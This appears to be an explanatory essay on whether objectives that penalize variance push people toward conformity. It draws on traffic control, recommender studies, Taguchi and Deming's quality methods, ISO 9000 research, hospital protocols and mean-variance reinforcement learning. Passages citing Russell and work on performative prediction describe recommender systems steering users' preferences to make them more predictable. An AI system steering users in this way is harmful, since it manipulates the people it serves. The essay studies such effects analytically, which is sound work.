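# Do objectives that penalize variance make people more alike?

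## What is penalized, and what it means for people to become alike

A variance-penalizing objective scores results lower the more they vary. For example, a factory may want parts that all measure nearly the same, and an investor may accept a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one. When a system acts on people, some of the variation in its results comes from differences between people and from changes in each person from day to day. The question is whether a system with such an objective, and enough influence over people, pushes them toward conformity.

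*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated office building where software sets hourly electricity prices for the workers. Each day the software receives the utility's prices and posts its own, and the workers shift their use toward the cheaper hours. The software earns points for keeping the energy bill low. Arnold and colleagues added a bonus for days when demand resembled demand on earlier days, and they note that this amounts to rewarding the software for reducing how much people's energy use changes from day to day. A moderate bonus made demand steadier than no bonus did, and the bill was just as low. With a bonus about twice as large, the software did worse than with none.

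The designers ask the software to maximize an objective, which is the points for a low bill plus the points for familiar demand. The points for a single step are the reward, and the total over one episode (one complete run) is the return. The policy is the rule by which the software chooses its actions, which here are prices. Training finds the policy, which can have effects that nobody asked for. In the simulation, the workers' consumption piled up just before the expensive hours, which Arnold and colleagues concede would be bad for the grid on a large scale.

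Variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean. A worker who uses 2 kilowatt-hours on half of all days and 6 on the other half uses a mean of 4 a day. Each day's use differs from that mean by 2, so the variance is 4.

Much of the evidence on whether software makes people alike concerns recommender systems, which choose which items to show each user, such as films, songs or news stories. The European Union's Digital Services Act, whose opening articles appear in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, defines the term broadly to include any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or decide its order, including the order of search results.

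### Three ways an objective can favor less variation

The simplest way to penalize variance is with an explicit penalty. In its basic form, the score is the mean result minus λ times the variance. Researchers have also built this form into learning systems. The weight λ sets how much the average result can fall in exchange for removing one unit of variance. Suppose one policy averages 10 points with a variance of 4, and a steadier one averages 9 with a variance of 1. At λ = 0.5 their scores are 8 and 8.5, so the steadier policy scores higher. At λ = 0.2 their scores are 9.2 and 8.8, so the steadier policy scores lower.

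Traffic engineers use something close to a variance penalty. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained an automated car in simulation to calm stop-and-go waves. At every step the car loses points for its own squared acceleration, for the average energy use of itself and the 24 simulated human drivers behind it, and for leaving gaps that are too large or too small. Acceleration averages roughly zero over a long drive, so penalizing its square is nearly the same as penalizing its variance. The acceleration penalty applies only to the automated car, and the drivers behind it become smoother because they are following a smoother car. Controllers of this general type later ran on a real highway, in what *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes as the largest such field test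 as of 2023.

A reward for predictable surroundings works differently. The software in the office simulation keeps a running average and spread of demand for each hour of the day, and loses points according to the squared distance between today's demand and that average. This closely resembles a variance penalty, but the software's own past prices helped shape the demand it treats as familiar. Rewarding accurate prediction can have the same effect if the predictor can influence what it predicts. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes a hypothetical video platform that rewards creators for consistency, so that the popularity of their videos becomes easier to forecast.

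Statistical fitting can also reduce variance without anyone wanting it to. If half of a group earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000, and nothing in the data tells the two halves apart, the guess with the smallest average squared error is $40,000 for everybody. Xie and Xie (2025) show this in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, where they asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans in a long-running survey. Given only age, race and gender, the model returned essentially the same figure for everyone who shared those characteristics, and its predictions varied much less than the real incomes. Adding people's occupations and past incomes brought some of the variance back. Xie and Xie attribute the effect to the aim of average accuracy and to common settings that make a chatbot favor the most likely next words. They did not test whether people who rely on such output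 become more alike.

Most deployed systems that critics accuse of making people more alike do not explicitly penalize variance. They maximize clicks, viewing time or accuracy, so any pressure toward sameness must be indirect.

### Whose variance falls

Even when an objective does reduce variance, people need not become more alike. Statisticians split the variance of any outcome Y, pooled over many people and many occasions, into two parts:

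Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | person)] + Var(E[Y | person])

This is the law of total variance. E stands for an average, and "| person" means "for a given person". The term E[Var(Y | person)] is the within-person variance, which is each person's variance across occasions, averaged over people. The term Var(E[Y | person]) is the between-person variance, which is the variance of people's individual averages.

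Suppose an office has two workers. Ana uses 2 or 6 kilowatt-hours a day, equally often, and Ben uses 8 or 12, also equally often. Each person's daily use has a variance of 4, so the within-person term is 4. Their averages are 4 and 10, each 3 away from the overall mean of 7, so the between-person term is 9 and the total variance is 13.

Suppose a pricing scheme makes both of them perfectly steady, Ana at 4 and Ben at 10. Total variance falls from 13 to 9, but they are as different from each other as before. If a scheme instead leads both of them to use 5 or 9, total variance falls to 4 and they do become alike, although each still varies as much from day to day. If Ana settles at 3.5 and Ben at 10.5, total variance falls slightly, to 12.25, so a system scored on reducing it would be rewarded even though the gap between them grew.

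People become more alike in this sense only when the between-person term falls. Here, "homogenization" means a fall in the differences between people, and "individual narrowing" means that one person's outcomes or choices become less varied.

Road experiments with real drivers show how easily steadier behavior can be mistaken for people becoming more alike. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 cars on a circular single-lane track, where stop-and-go waves soon formed, and then switched one car to automatic speed control. The standard deviation of speed (the square root of the variance) fell from 3.31 to 0.64 meters per second at the best setting. Nobody could overtake, so over several laps every driver had practically the same average speed, with or without the waves. The fall was therefore almost entirely within-person,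 meaning that each driver's own speed became steadier.

On an open highway, it is harder to separate steadier driving by each person from smaller differences between drivers. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, ran one controlled car through the Nashville rush hour and compared traffic ahead of it with traffic up to 400 meters behind it. Speed variance was 19.6 ahead and 9.4 behind, which is 52% lower. They pooled all cars and all moments, so the figure combines the two effects in unknown proportions.

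Short records can also make people seem to become more alike when they haven't. A person's average over a few days is partly luck, which adds to the apparent differences between people. In a large group with independent days, luck raises the variance of people's measured averages by the within-person variance divided by the number of days. With a within-person variance of 4 and four days of data, it adds 1. If everyone then stops varying from day to day, this extra variance disappears, and the measured averages move closer together although nobody's true average has changed.

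### Measuring likeness in choices

Energy use and speed are numbers, but films and songs are not, so studies of recommender systems need other measures.

Many researchers use Shannon entropy to measure the variety in what one person plays. They multiply each item's or category's share of the person's plays by the natural logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign. Someone who plays only one item scores 0, an even split between two items scores 0.69, and an even split among four scores 1.39. Individual narrowing is a fall in this score.

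Pairwise similarity compares two users at a time, for instance by the fraction of their combined items that both chose. In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) measure likeness by this kind of overlap, and state that they are not studying underlying preferences. They also separate two causes of rising overlap, people choosing a more similar mix of items and people consuming more. If two people each pick one of four items at random, they will match a quarter of the time. If each picks two, they will share at least one item five times out of six, with no change in taste.

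The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) measures concentration across items rather than people. It is the sum of each item's squared share of plays, which equals the chance that two randomly drawn plays are of the same item. It rises toward one as plays concentrate on fewer items. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, uses it to compare the current recommender with alternatives.

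An example in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, shows why one measure is not enough. Four users start by playing one item each, A, B, C and D respectively. A recommender then leads all of them to play both A and B. Each user now plays a wider range of items, but the users have become more alike. The table adds a case in which everyone plays all four items equally.

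| What the four users play | Entropy of one person's choices | Overlap between any two users | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (AB) for everyone | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (ABCD) for everyone | 1.39 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row the users are identical, but the HHI is the same as when they had nothing in common. Like total variance, the HHI pools variety within each person's choices with differences between people, so a change in HHI alone doesn't show whether users became more or less alike.

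Holtz and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their own experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify, where personalization narrowed what each person listened to but made listeners less alike. They measured the differences between listeners, which they call "intragroup diversity", by how far each person's mix of categories was from the group's average mix.

### The four links

The claim that variance-penalizing objectives make people more alike depends on four conditions. The objective must favor less variation, the system must be able to influence people, it must reduce variation by making them more alike, and the change must last. Evidence for one condition does not establish the others.

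An objective clearly favors less variation when its designers wrote in a penalty for variation, but this is much harder to determine for a system that maximizes clicks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that such systems favor predictable people, in a passage from his book *Human Compatible* quoted in the forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. He says the best way to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences so that the users become more predictable, because it is easier to find items they will click on. His argument is about what the objective would reward, and the post is about whether there is evidence that this happens.

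Influence is a matter of degree. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that if a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. They distinguish two ways of predicting well: learning, which means fitting people as they are, and steering, which means moving them toward behavior that is easier to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists the tension between accuracy and steering as a recurring theme. Hardt and colleagues call a firm's capacity to steer its "performative power", defined as the largest average change in people's data that any action open to the firm could cause. A firm with little performative power can do no better than learn. Influence can create a feedback loop, in which the system learns from behavior that its earlier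 outputs shaped.

Discussions most often skip the step from people being predictable to people being alike. If Ana is always at 4 and Ben is always at 10, software that can tell them apart can predict both without error, so moving them closer together would not improve its predictions. Russell's own example is that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict. If a system moved users toward both extremes, each user would become more predictable and the population would become more divided. Convergence is more plausible when a system treats everyone the same way, or when a recommender has a popularity bias, meaning that it shows popular items more often than users' tastes warrant.

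Lasting change is the hardest part to establish. On the circular track, the traffic wave came back once the human driver took over the controlled car again, and on the Nashville highway, the oscillations reappeared about 600 meters behind the controlled car. The Spotify effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended. Purchases can also overlap more with little change in taste, since recommendations may only have made people aware of the same products, as Hosanagar and colleagues note. A change in what people produce or choose while a system is running is therefore weak evidence that their tastes have changed. Testing for that requires observing them after the system's influence has stopped.

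## Experience from factories and hospitals

Manufacturers began penalizing variation about a century ago to make parts, film and paint more uniform. Their methods also changed how people worked, and hospitals later used the same methods in treating patients.

### How variation came to count as a loss

In the 1920s the physicist Walter Shewhart, who worked for the Bell telephone companies, distinguished two sources of variation in a factory's output. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present, such as slight differences in raw material. A special cause is a particular disturbance, such as a worn tool. Engineers can find and remove a special cause, but common causes keep producing the same spread until someone changes the process.

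Shewhart's control chart helps to distinguish chance variation from variation with a specific cause. It plots results against two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. Suppose 10% of all parts are defective and each worker makes 50. The average is 5 defects per worker, and chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.1, so the upper limit is about 11.4. Among a few dozen equally good workers, chance regularly produces gaps as large as the one between 2 defects and 9.

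The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who popularized Shewhart's methods, taught this point with a bowl of red and white beads. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) describes a version in which each student in a business class gets a small bag of candy and counts the red pieces, which stand for defects. The teacher rewards the students with the fewest and scolds those with the most, although none of them has any control over the number. The teacher also secretly gives three students larger bags, which is a special cause, but only one of the three stood out on the chart from 2003. When workers' figures differ only by chance, a manager who pushes everyone to match the best figure is trying to remove differences between the workers that don't exist.

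A control chart shows whether a process is stable, but it doesn't put a price on variation. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi did that with a formula that became well known in the United States in the 1980s. Inspectors had traditionally passed every part that fell inside set limits, so a part just inside the limit counted as being as good as a perfect one. Taguchi instead charged every part a loss of

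L(y) = k(y − m)²

Here y is the measured value, m is the target, and k converts squared distance into money. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material*, a companion to a statistics textbook for engineers, explains that the loss represents the cost to society when a product misses its target.

To find the average of this loss, let μ be the average of y and σ² its variance, and write y − m as (y − μ) + (μ − m). Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the deviations from μ cancel out. The average loss is therefore k[(μ − m)² + σ²]. The distance μ − m is the bias, so a factory's average loss is proportional to its squared bias plus its variance.

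Suppose a shaft should be 10 millimeters thick, and one that is off by 0.5 millimeters costs $5 to fix. Then k is 5 ÷ 0.25, or $20 per squared millimeter. One machine averages exactly 10 millimeters with a standard deviation of 0.3, so its average loss is 20 × 0.09, or $1.80 per shaft. Another averages 10.2 millimeters with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its average loss is 20 × (0.04 + 0.01), or $1.00 per shaft. The steadier machine has the lower loss even though its average is off target, and recentering it would cut the loss to $0.20.

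When the average is on target, minimizing this loss means minimizing variance, much as with a reward that has a variance penalty. Applied to people, the formula rewards conformity if everyone shares the same target m, but not necessarily if each person has their own. For the office workers Ana and Ben, with k = 1 and a shared target of 7, the average loss equals their total variance of 13 and reaches zero only if both settle at 7. If each one's target is their own average, 4 for Ana and 10 for Ben, the average loss starts at 4 and reaches zero once each of them stays steady at that average.

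### Designing for varied conditions

Taguchi also promoted robust design, a way to get steady results without making conditions uniform. Engineers choose a product's features so that it works about equally well in all the conditions in which it will be used. The idea is older than Taguchi. The textbook supplement gives the example of airliners, which are designed to fly about as well in a thunderstorm as in clear air.

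The supplement describes an experiment on a rubbery connector that had to stay on a nylon tube in a car engine. The engineers could choose four features, including the thickness of the connector's wall and the amount of adhesive. They could not control the temperature, humidity or elapsed time that each connector would face in use, but they could set all three for a test. They tried nine combinations of features, each under the same eight sets of conditions, for a total of 72 tests. The average force needed to pull the connector off ranged from 17.5 to 22.8 across the combinations. A medium-tight fit gave the highest force, and with that fit humidity had almost no effect on the force.

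Taguchi's statistical methods have drawn more criticism than the general idea. The supplement notes that the 72 tests could not show how the four features affect one another, and that a better plan would have needed only 32 tests. The engineers also ran their five final tests with all three outside conditions at their low settings, so good results could confirm that the connector was strong, but not that it was robust.

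Robust design matters for people because it can make a result vary less without making the conditions that affect it vary less. Suppose a result changes by b units for every unit of change in some condition z. Then z adds b² times its own variance to the variance of the result. If b is 2 and the variance of z is 9, z adds 36. A designer who cuts b to 0.5 reduces that to 2.25 without changing how much z varies. With b still at 2, the variance of z would have to fall from 9 to about 0.56 to achieve the same reduction.

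If z is a trait that differs between people, such as height or reading speed, then lowering b means accommodating them, and shrinking the variance of z means making them more alike. The score is the same either way. Taguchi's engineers had to accommodate the conditions because they could not control the humidity under the hood of a customer's car. Software that can influence its users can do either, and an objective that measures only the variance of the result favors accommodation only if it is easier.

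### Correcting after every result

A manager who wants less variation can easily produce more of it. Deming showed this with a funnel. Someone drops a marble through it toward a target on a sheet of paper, marks where the marble stops, and tries to get the next one closer. Olsen lists four rules for doing so:

1. Leave the funnel where it is.
2. Move it from its present position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.
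3. Do the same, but measure the move from the target.
4. Place the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped.

Leaving the funnel alone works best. Suppose the marble stops 3 centimeters to the right of the target by chance. Under the second rule, the funnel moves 3 centimeters to the left. If the next marble would have stopped 1 centimeter to the left of the target, it now stops 4 centimeters to the left.

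Suppose each drop has an independent random error e with variance σ². If the funnel is never moved, each drop misses by e, so the misses have variance σ². Under the second rule, each move cancels the funnel's old displacement and leaves it displaced by the opposite of the previous error. Each miss is therefore the new error minus the previous one. The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the misses have variance 2σ², twice that of the untouched funnel.

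The other two corrections do worse, because the variance after n drops is nσ² and so keeps growing. Under the third rule, the marble swings from side to side more and more widely, and under the fourth it wanders off. Olsen compares the fourth rule to an operator who matches each piece, for instance in color, to the previous one and never to the original. If ten operators worked that way, each operator's batches would closely resemble the ones just before, but the ten operators' work would drift apart. Rewarding people for resembling their own recent past can therefore make them less like one another.

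The Deming Institute applies Deming's word "tampering" to managers who react in this way, for example by rewriting company policy after the latest survey of employees. But the argument assumes that the errors are independent. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) objected that errors are seldom independent in industries that run continuously, where engineers had used active control with excellent results for decades. In a chemical plant, for example, a change in the raw material may affect the output for hours.

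The algebra supports him. If ρ is the correlation between one disturbance and the next, the second rule gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0 the variance is 2σ², the doubling in Deming's experiment. When ρ is above 0.5, correction produces less variance than leaving the funnel alone, and at ρ = 0.9 it removes 80% of the variance. The same reasoning applies to a system that acts on people. A change in someone's behavior may be temporary or lasting, and reacting to every temporary change adds variation.

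### Quality programs and new ideas

From the 1980s on, companies extended quality control from machines to office procedures and product development. Under programs such as Six Sigma and ISO 9000, a firm maps how it does things, removes wasteful steps, then keeps to the improved version. The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 9000, a family of standards, in 1987. Outside auditors certify that a firm has written down its procedures and follows them.

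Mary Benner, a former Honeywell executive who became a management professor, suspected that this discouraged new ideas. Savings in an existing process are easy to measure and arrive soon, she told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, while the value of a technology that doesn't exist yet is hard to measure. She said that managers who reward measurable progress therefore crowd out work on new technology. She added that creative people resist fixed procedures, and that the people comfortable with such procedures are not the most innovative. If so, a firm's staff could become more alike because unusual people leave, even if nobody changes.

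Benner and Harvard's Michael Tushman tested the idea in *Process management and technological innovation* (2002), using data from 1980 to 1999 on firms that made paint or photographic products. Photography was in upheaval as digital cameras replaced film, while paint makers mostly worked on reducing costs and solvents. Benner and Tushman counted each firm's ISO 9000 certifications and patents, and measured how far each patent built on knowledge the firm had used in its earlier patents.

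As certifications rose, firms in both industries produced more patents that built on familiar knowledge, both in number and as a share of the total. The number of patents that rested entirely on knowledge new to the firm fell significantly in photography, but the effect in paint was weaker. Moderately new work also declined in photography, according to Knowledge at Wharton, as patents that drew on familiar knowledge for 80% or more replaced those that drew on it for up to about 40%.

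The pressure on the firms in the study came from a requirement to follow consistent procedures, and none had a formula that subtracted points for variance. The firms' output changed, but the patents do not show whether the inventors' own interests did. Benner and Tushman also compared each firm with its own past, so their result is the company equivalent of individual narrowing. Firms that each narrow to a different specialty may well become less alike.

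Benner's later study, *Dynamic or static capabilities?* (2009), looked at products instead of patents and followed photography firms for a decade during the shift from film to digital. Firms that adopted more ISO 9000 practices responded more weakly to new generations of digital technology. The effect was larger among established film companies than among entrants from other industries, which suggests that consistent procedures do the most harm where they preserve methods that are going out of date.

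Other researchers have found the opposite association with broader measures. In *Process Institutionalization Crowds Out Innovativeness?*, Yiu, Lam and Yeung (2021) found that firms spent more on research and development after ISO 9000 certification. They argue that stable routines support research. The certified firms also cut this spending more sharply in recessions and raised it more when they had resources to spare. In *Two Sides Of The Same Coin?*, Wayoro, Nonguierma and Parkouda (2024), who work for Canada's national standards body, compared 81 countries from 1993 to 2019. They found that certification under ISO 9001, the main standard in the ISO 9000 family, was associated with more patent applications, their measure of innovation.

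These results are compatible with Benner and Tushman's work, because a firm can spend more money and file more patents while staying closer to what it already knows. Benner had warned that a company that applies process management to its patenting may judge success by the number of patents and end up with more of them, each less innovative. But the newer studies count against the broader claim that standard procedures suppress research altogether.

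More seriously, nobody assigned the certificates at random. The two trends went together in firms followed for 20 years, but a third factor could have caused both. A firm under pressure to cut costs, for instance, might seek certification and also give up its riskier research. Firms also choose whether to stay certified. In *Decertification in quality-management standards by incrementally and radically innovative organizations*, Clougherty and Grajek (2022) studied up to 1,755 such decisions at facilities in 50 countries. Innovative organizations tended to keep their certificates, but those with radical innovations were more likely to drop them than those with incremental ones. Such choices can produce a correlation between certification and familiar ideas even if the standard changes nobody's behavior.

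A certificate is also an imperfect sign of how a firm works. *Decoupling of a management standard*, a comparison of 21 certified organizations, describes how managers obtain certification without adopting all of the standard's rules. The number of certificates is therefore only a rough measure of the pressure toward uniform procedures.

The best-known corporate stories are even weaker evidence. The manufacturer 3M adopted Six Sigma under a chief executive who came from General Electric, and his successor later complained about the danger of valuing "sameness" above creativity. Motorola, where Six Sigma began, failed to follow its very successful RAZR phone with another breakthrough. Benner and Tushman (2015) retell both stories in *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award* but concede that they can't support a causal claim, since Motorola, for example, also had to compete with the iPhone.

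### Keeping routine work apart from exploration

Benner and Tushman recommended that companies keep their quality programs but limit them to routine work. In what they call an ambidextrous organization, routine work and exploration are in separate units of the same business. The routine unit standardizes its procedures and measures its savings, and the exploring unit is exempt from both. Senior managers oversee the two units and decide where one can use what the other has learned. As a variance penalty, this is a high λ in one unit and a λ of zero in the other, instead of a medium λ everywhere.

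Other management scholars proposed that a firm instead alternate between periods of efficiency and periods of exploration, expect the same employees to do both, or move the new work into an independent company. In their 2015 review, Benner and Tushman conclude that separate units matter most while a technology is young and new projects are easy to crowd out. Once a project has won support and customers, the firm can combine the two kinds of work. If neither kind of work gains from the other, an independent company does better than either arrangement.

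Many studies have found that firms able to do both kinds of work perform better, especially in uncertain markets, but this may be because successful firms have more money to explore with. Benner and Tushman also came to think that separate units are necessary but not sufficient, because senior managers must be able to run two units with conflicting demands. Benner told Knowledge at Wharton that process management tends to "bleed" into other parts of a company unless managers prevent it. Separation also protects only the people in the exploring unit, while everyone else still works under the standard procedures.

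### Treatment protocols that clinicians can override

The case for reducing variation is stronger in medicine, because variation can kill patients. According to HealthBlawg (2016), wide variation in how hospitals carry out a clinical process is itself a major cause of harm, and it makes improvement difficult because there is no stable baseline for judging a change.

Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital system in Utah and Idaho, has applied Deming's ideas since 1988. Brent James, a physician who led much of that work, called the method "shared baselines", and *Shared baselines as a guide to protocols* (2015) lists the steps. A team picks an important clinical process, writes a guideline from the best evidence and builds it into the daily routine. Doctors may depart from the guideline when a patient's needs require it. The organization learns from these departures and tries to eliminate variation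 that comes from the professionals while keeping variation that comes from the patients.

Two doctors might each treat one mild and one severe case, the first giving doses of 4 and 8 and the second giving 8 and 12. The variance of the four doses is 8, half of it from the patients' conditions and half from the doctors' habits. If both doctors adopt doses of 6 and 10, the variance falls to 4, and a patient's dose no longer depends on the doctor. An objective that penalized all variance in doses would favor giving everyone a dose of 8, which would reduce the variance to zero but give the mild case too much and the severe case too little. James's method deliberately makes doctors more alike, so that the remaining differences in treatment reflect differences between patients.

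Intermountain reports large gains. In Hunter's *Deming's Ideas Applied at Intermountain Healthcare Since 1988*, James and his colleague Lucy Savitz say that after the organization showed physicians data on how much their practices varied, the physicians led most of the changes themselves and variation among them declined. The average cost of a hip replacement fell from more than $12,000 in 1987 to about $8,000 in 1989, while results for patients stayed as good as before. In *Improving Quality, Lowering Costs*, his 2011 testimony to the US Senate, Poulsen put the death rate from sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, at under 5% at Intermountain and roughly 40% nationally. Poulsen was an Intermountain executive arguing for a change in how the government pays hospitals, and the comparison does not adjust for how sick the patients were. He credited consistent use of the same best practices,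 but also said that clinicians did not have to follow the protocols absolutely.

The organization's protocol for mechanical ventilators applies the same rule to every patient, but the settings depend on the patient's body. For patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous lung injury, smaller breaths from the machine improve the chances of recovery. Knighton, Kean and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence to lung-protective ventilation*, describe software that recommends the settings. They used a threshold of 6.5 milliliters of air per kilogram of predicted body weight, which depends on height. At that threshold, a patient with a predicted weight of 50 kilograms gets 325 milliliters per breath, and a patient at 75 kilograms gets about 488.

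Once a physician has ordered the protocol, the software issues instructions based on blood tests and oxygen readings. A respiratory therapist must accept or reject each instruction and give a reason for any rejection. But across 17 intensive care units, staff used the software for only 28% of ventilated patients, ranging from 0 to 91% by hospital. Staff started 42% of patients at or below the recommended volume, although the clinicians Knighton and colleagues interviewed at three of the units described this as standard practice.

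Some of those clinicians felt that a computerized protocol took away their autonomy. Clinicians at the unit that followed it least more often went back to familiar methods when a patient didn't improve. Such departures may reflect habit, but may also reflect something the protocol missed. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* points out that protocols come from carefully controlled trials and often fail to account for the circumstances and resources of a real hospital.

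James's last step depends on telling these cases apart, which therapists' recorded reasons make possible. The guideline probably needs an exception if therapists keep rejecting an instruction for the same kind of patient, whereas one therapist's repeated rejections across different patients are the sort of variation James wanted to eliminate. These steps describe how the method is supposed to work, not how often Intermountain has rewritten a guideline because a clinician departed from it.

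## What the mathematics implies when people are part of the system

A hospital can ask a therapist why a treatment departed from the guideline, but a learning system is normally guided only by its score. Its response to variation therefore depends on which variance the score includes and how much each way of reducing that variance worsens the rest of the score.

In reinforcement learning, software learns a policy by trial and error, from the rewards that follow its actions. The usual goal is the highest average return. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also takes account of how much the return varies, often with the basic variance penalty:

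E[G] − λVar(G)

where G is the return from one episode.

Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021) tested such an objective in a simulated building with four rooms, in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*. The software steered an agent that earned 50 points for reaching a goal. One patch of floor gave random rewards with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8, and the remaining squares gave zero. Crossing the patch did not change the average return, so training only for the highest average return did not discourage it. With a variance penalty, the software learned to avoid the patch by taking a different hallway.

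Reducing variance often lowers the average too. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, trained a controller in a simulation based on 970 minutes of sensor data from a superconducting-wire factory. The wire is better when it can carry more current without loss. With a small penalty on variance, the standard deviation of that current fell by 74%, from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes, but the average also fell by 6.3%. With a penalty 100 times larger, the standard deviation was higher, at 21.3 amperes. Panda and colleagues explain that the large penalty outweighed the reward for performance, and the controller settled on doing nearly the same thing all the time.

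The variation in these tests came from floor squares and a heater. When people are the source of the variation, a system may have more ways to reduce it.

### Which variance the penalty includes

Suppose each episode is one user's time with a service. The law of total variance then splits the objective into three terms:

E[G] − λE[Var(G | person)] − λVar(E[G | person])

The last term contains the between-person variance, so if the other two terms stay the same, reducing that variance by one unit raises the score by λ. As in robust design, the objective rewards making users behave alike just as much as it rewards serving different users equally well.

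Some researchers penalize the variance of single rewards instead. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, were thinking of investment banks, which have to watch their positions every day and not just at the end of the year. They penalize Var(R), where R is the reward at one step. They also prove that a low Var(R) limits the variance of the whole return:

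Var(G) ≤ Var(R) / (1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the variance of the return is at most 100 times the per-step variance.

The two penalties can favor opposite results. For example, a service might score each user on two days, with no discounting. If every user scores 2 on the first day and 8 on the second, everyone's return is 10, so Var(G) is 0, but the per-step variance is 9. If half of the users instead score 4 on both days and the other half score 6 on both, the average return is still 10, but Var(G) is 4 and the per-step variance is 1.

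A penalty on the variance of the whole return favors the first version, in which users have identical totals, while a per-step penalty favors the second, in which each user is steady. The per-step penalty also counts differences between people, because it pools the steps of all users. In the second version, the per-step variance is 1, and all of it comes from the gap between the two groups.

Jain and colleagues' penalty can leave out those differences. It uses the variance of the return for each starting state, which is the situation the software observes when an episode begins. If that state identifies the user, the software compares each user's returns only with that user's own average, and the between-person term disappears. If all users have the same starting state, the penalty includes that term. The daily energy use of the office workers Ana and Ben has a total variance of 13. The penalized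 variance would be 4 if the software could tell them apart at the start and 13 if it could not.

### A shared target that moves

The per-step objective has another form that shows how it treats each person. For any number y, the average of (R − y)² equals Var(R) + (E[R] − y)², which is the same split into variance and squared bias as in Taguchi's loss. It follows that

E[R − λ(R − y)²] = E[R] − λVar(R) − λ(E[R] − y)²

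The last term is zero when y equals the average reward and lowers the total for any other y. The per-step objective E[R] − λVar(R) is therefore the maximum over y of E[R − λ(R − y)²].

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use this form to get around a practical difficulty. The variance penalty on one step depends on the average reward, which changes whenever training changes the policy. Ordinary training methods need a reward rule that stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues' method, mean-variance policy iteration, alternates between two steps:

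1. Set y to the average reward under the current policy.
2. Keep y fixed and find the policy with the highest average of R − λ(R − y)².

If both steps are carried out exactly, the score never falls, because the new policy does at least as well as the old one with y fixed, and resetting y to the new average cannot lower the score. Zhang and colleagues tested an approximate version on eight simulated robot tasks. Judged by mean return minus variance, it beat the same learning method without a penalty on six. On one task, in which a two-legged robot runs, the variance fell by 98% and the average return by 44%.

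If the rewards come from people, y works like Taguchi's target m, but it is the current average over all users instead of a value an engineer chooses. Every user has the same target. At λ = 0.5 and y = 9.2, a user with an outcome of 6 contributes 6 − 0.5 × 3.2², or 0.88 points, and a user with an outcome of 10 contributes 9.68. Moving a user from 6 to 10 therefore raises that user's contribution by 8.8 points, although the outcome improves by only 4.

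Outcomes far above the average also lose points. An outcome's contribution peaks at y + 1/(2λ), which is 10.2 here. Above y + 1/λ, or 11.2, an outcome contributes less than an exactly average one, and an outcome of 14 contributes only 2.48.

This can stop a system from learning its task at all. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze in which each step earns −1 point and reaching the goal earns 20. Early in training, the average reward is close to −1, so at λ = 0.1 the goal is worth 20 − 0.1 × 21², or about −24 points. In the paper's experiments, software trained with this kind of modified reward did not reach the goal, even though a path with no randomness led there.

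Penalizing the variance of the whole return can also make it worthwhile to hold back good results. Say a user's first week is worth 0 or 10 points with equal probability, and after a good week the system could add another 4 points with no drawback. At λ = 0.1, planning to add them gives a return of 0 or 14, with a mean of 7, a variance of 49 and a score of 2.1. Planning to withhold them gives 0 or 10, with a mean of 5, a variance of 25 and a score of 2.5. Withholding is therefore the better plan at the start, but once the good week has happened, adding 4 certain points is plainly better.

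*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) lists this kind of inconsistency over time as a general weakness of mean-variance objectives. Xia (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*, explains that because of it, the standard planning method, which builds the best plan backward from the best later decisions, does not work. Xia's method improves the policy step by step, but in general it is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, which may be worse than some very different policy. Training therefore may not find the policy with the highest score.

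### An example with two groups of users

In a hypothetical service, 80% of users have a mean outcome of 10 and a variance of 1, and the other 20% have a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. Users within each group are identical, so these are within-person variances.

The overall mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. The within-person term is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The majority's average is 0.8 above the overall mean and the minority's is 3.2 below it, so the between-person term is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 3.2² = 2.56. The total variance is 4.16.

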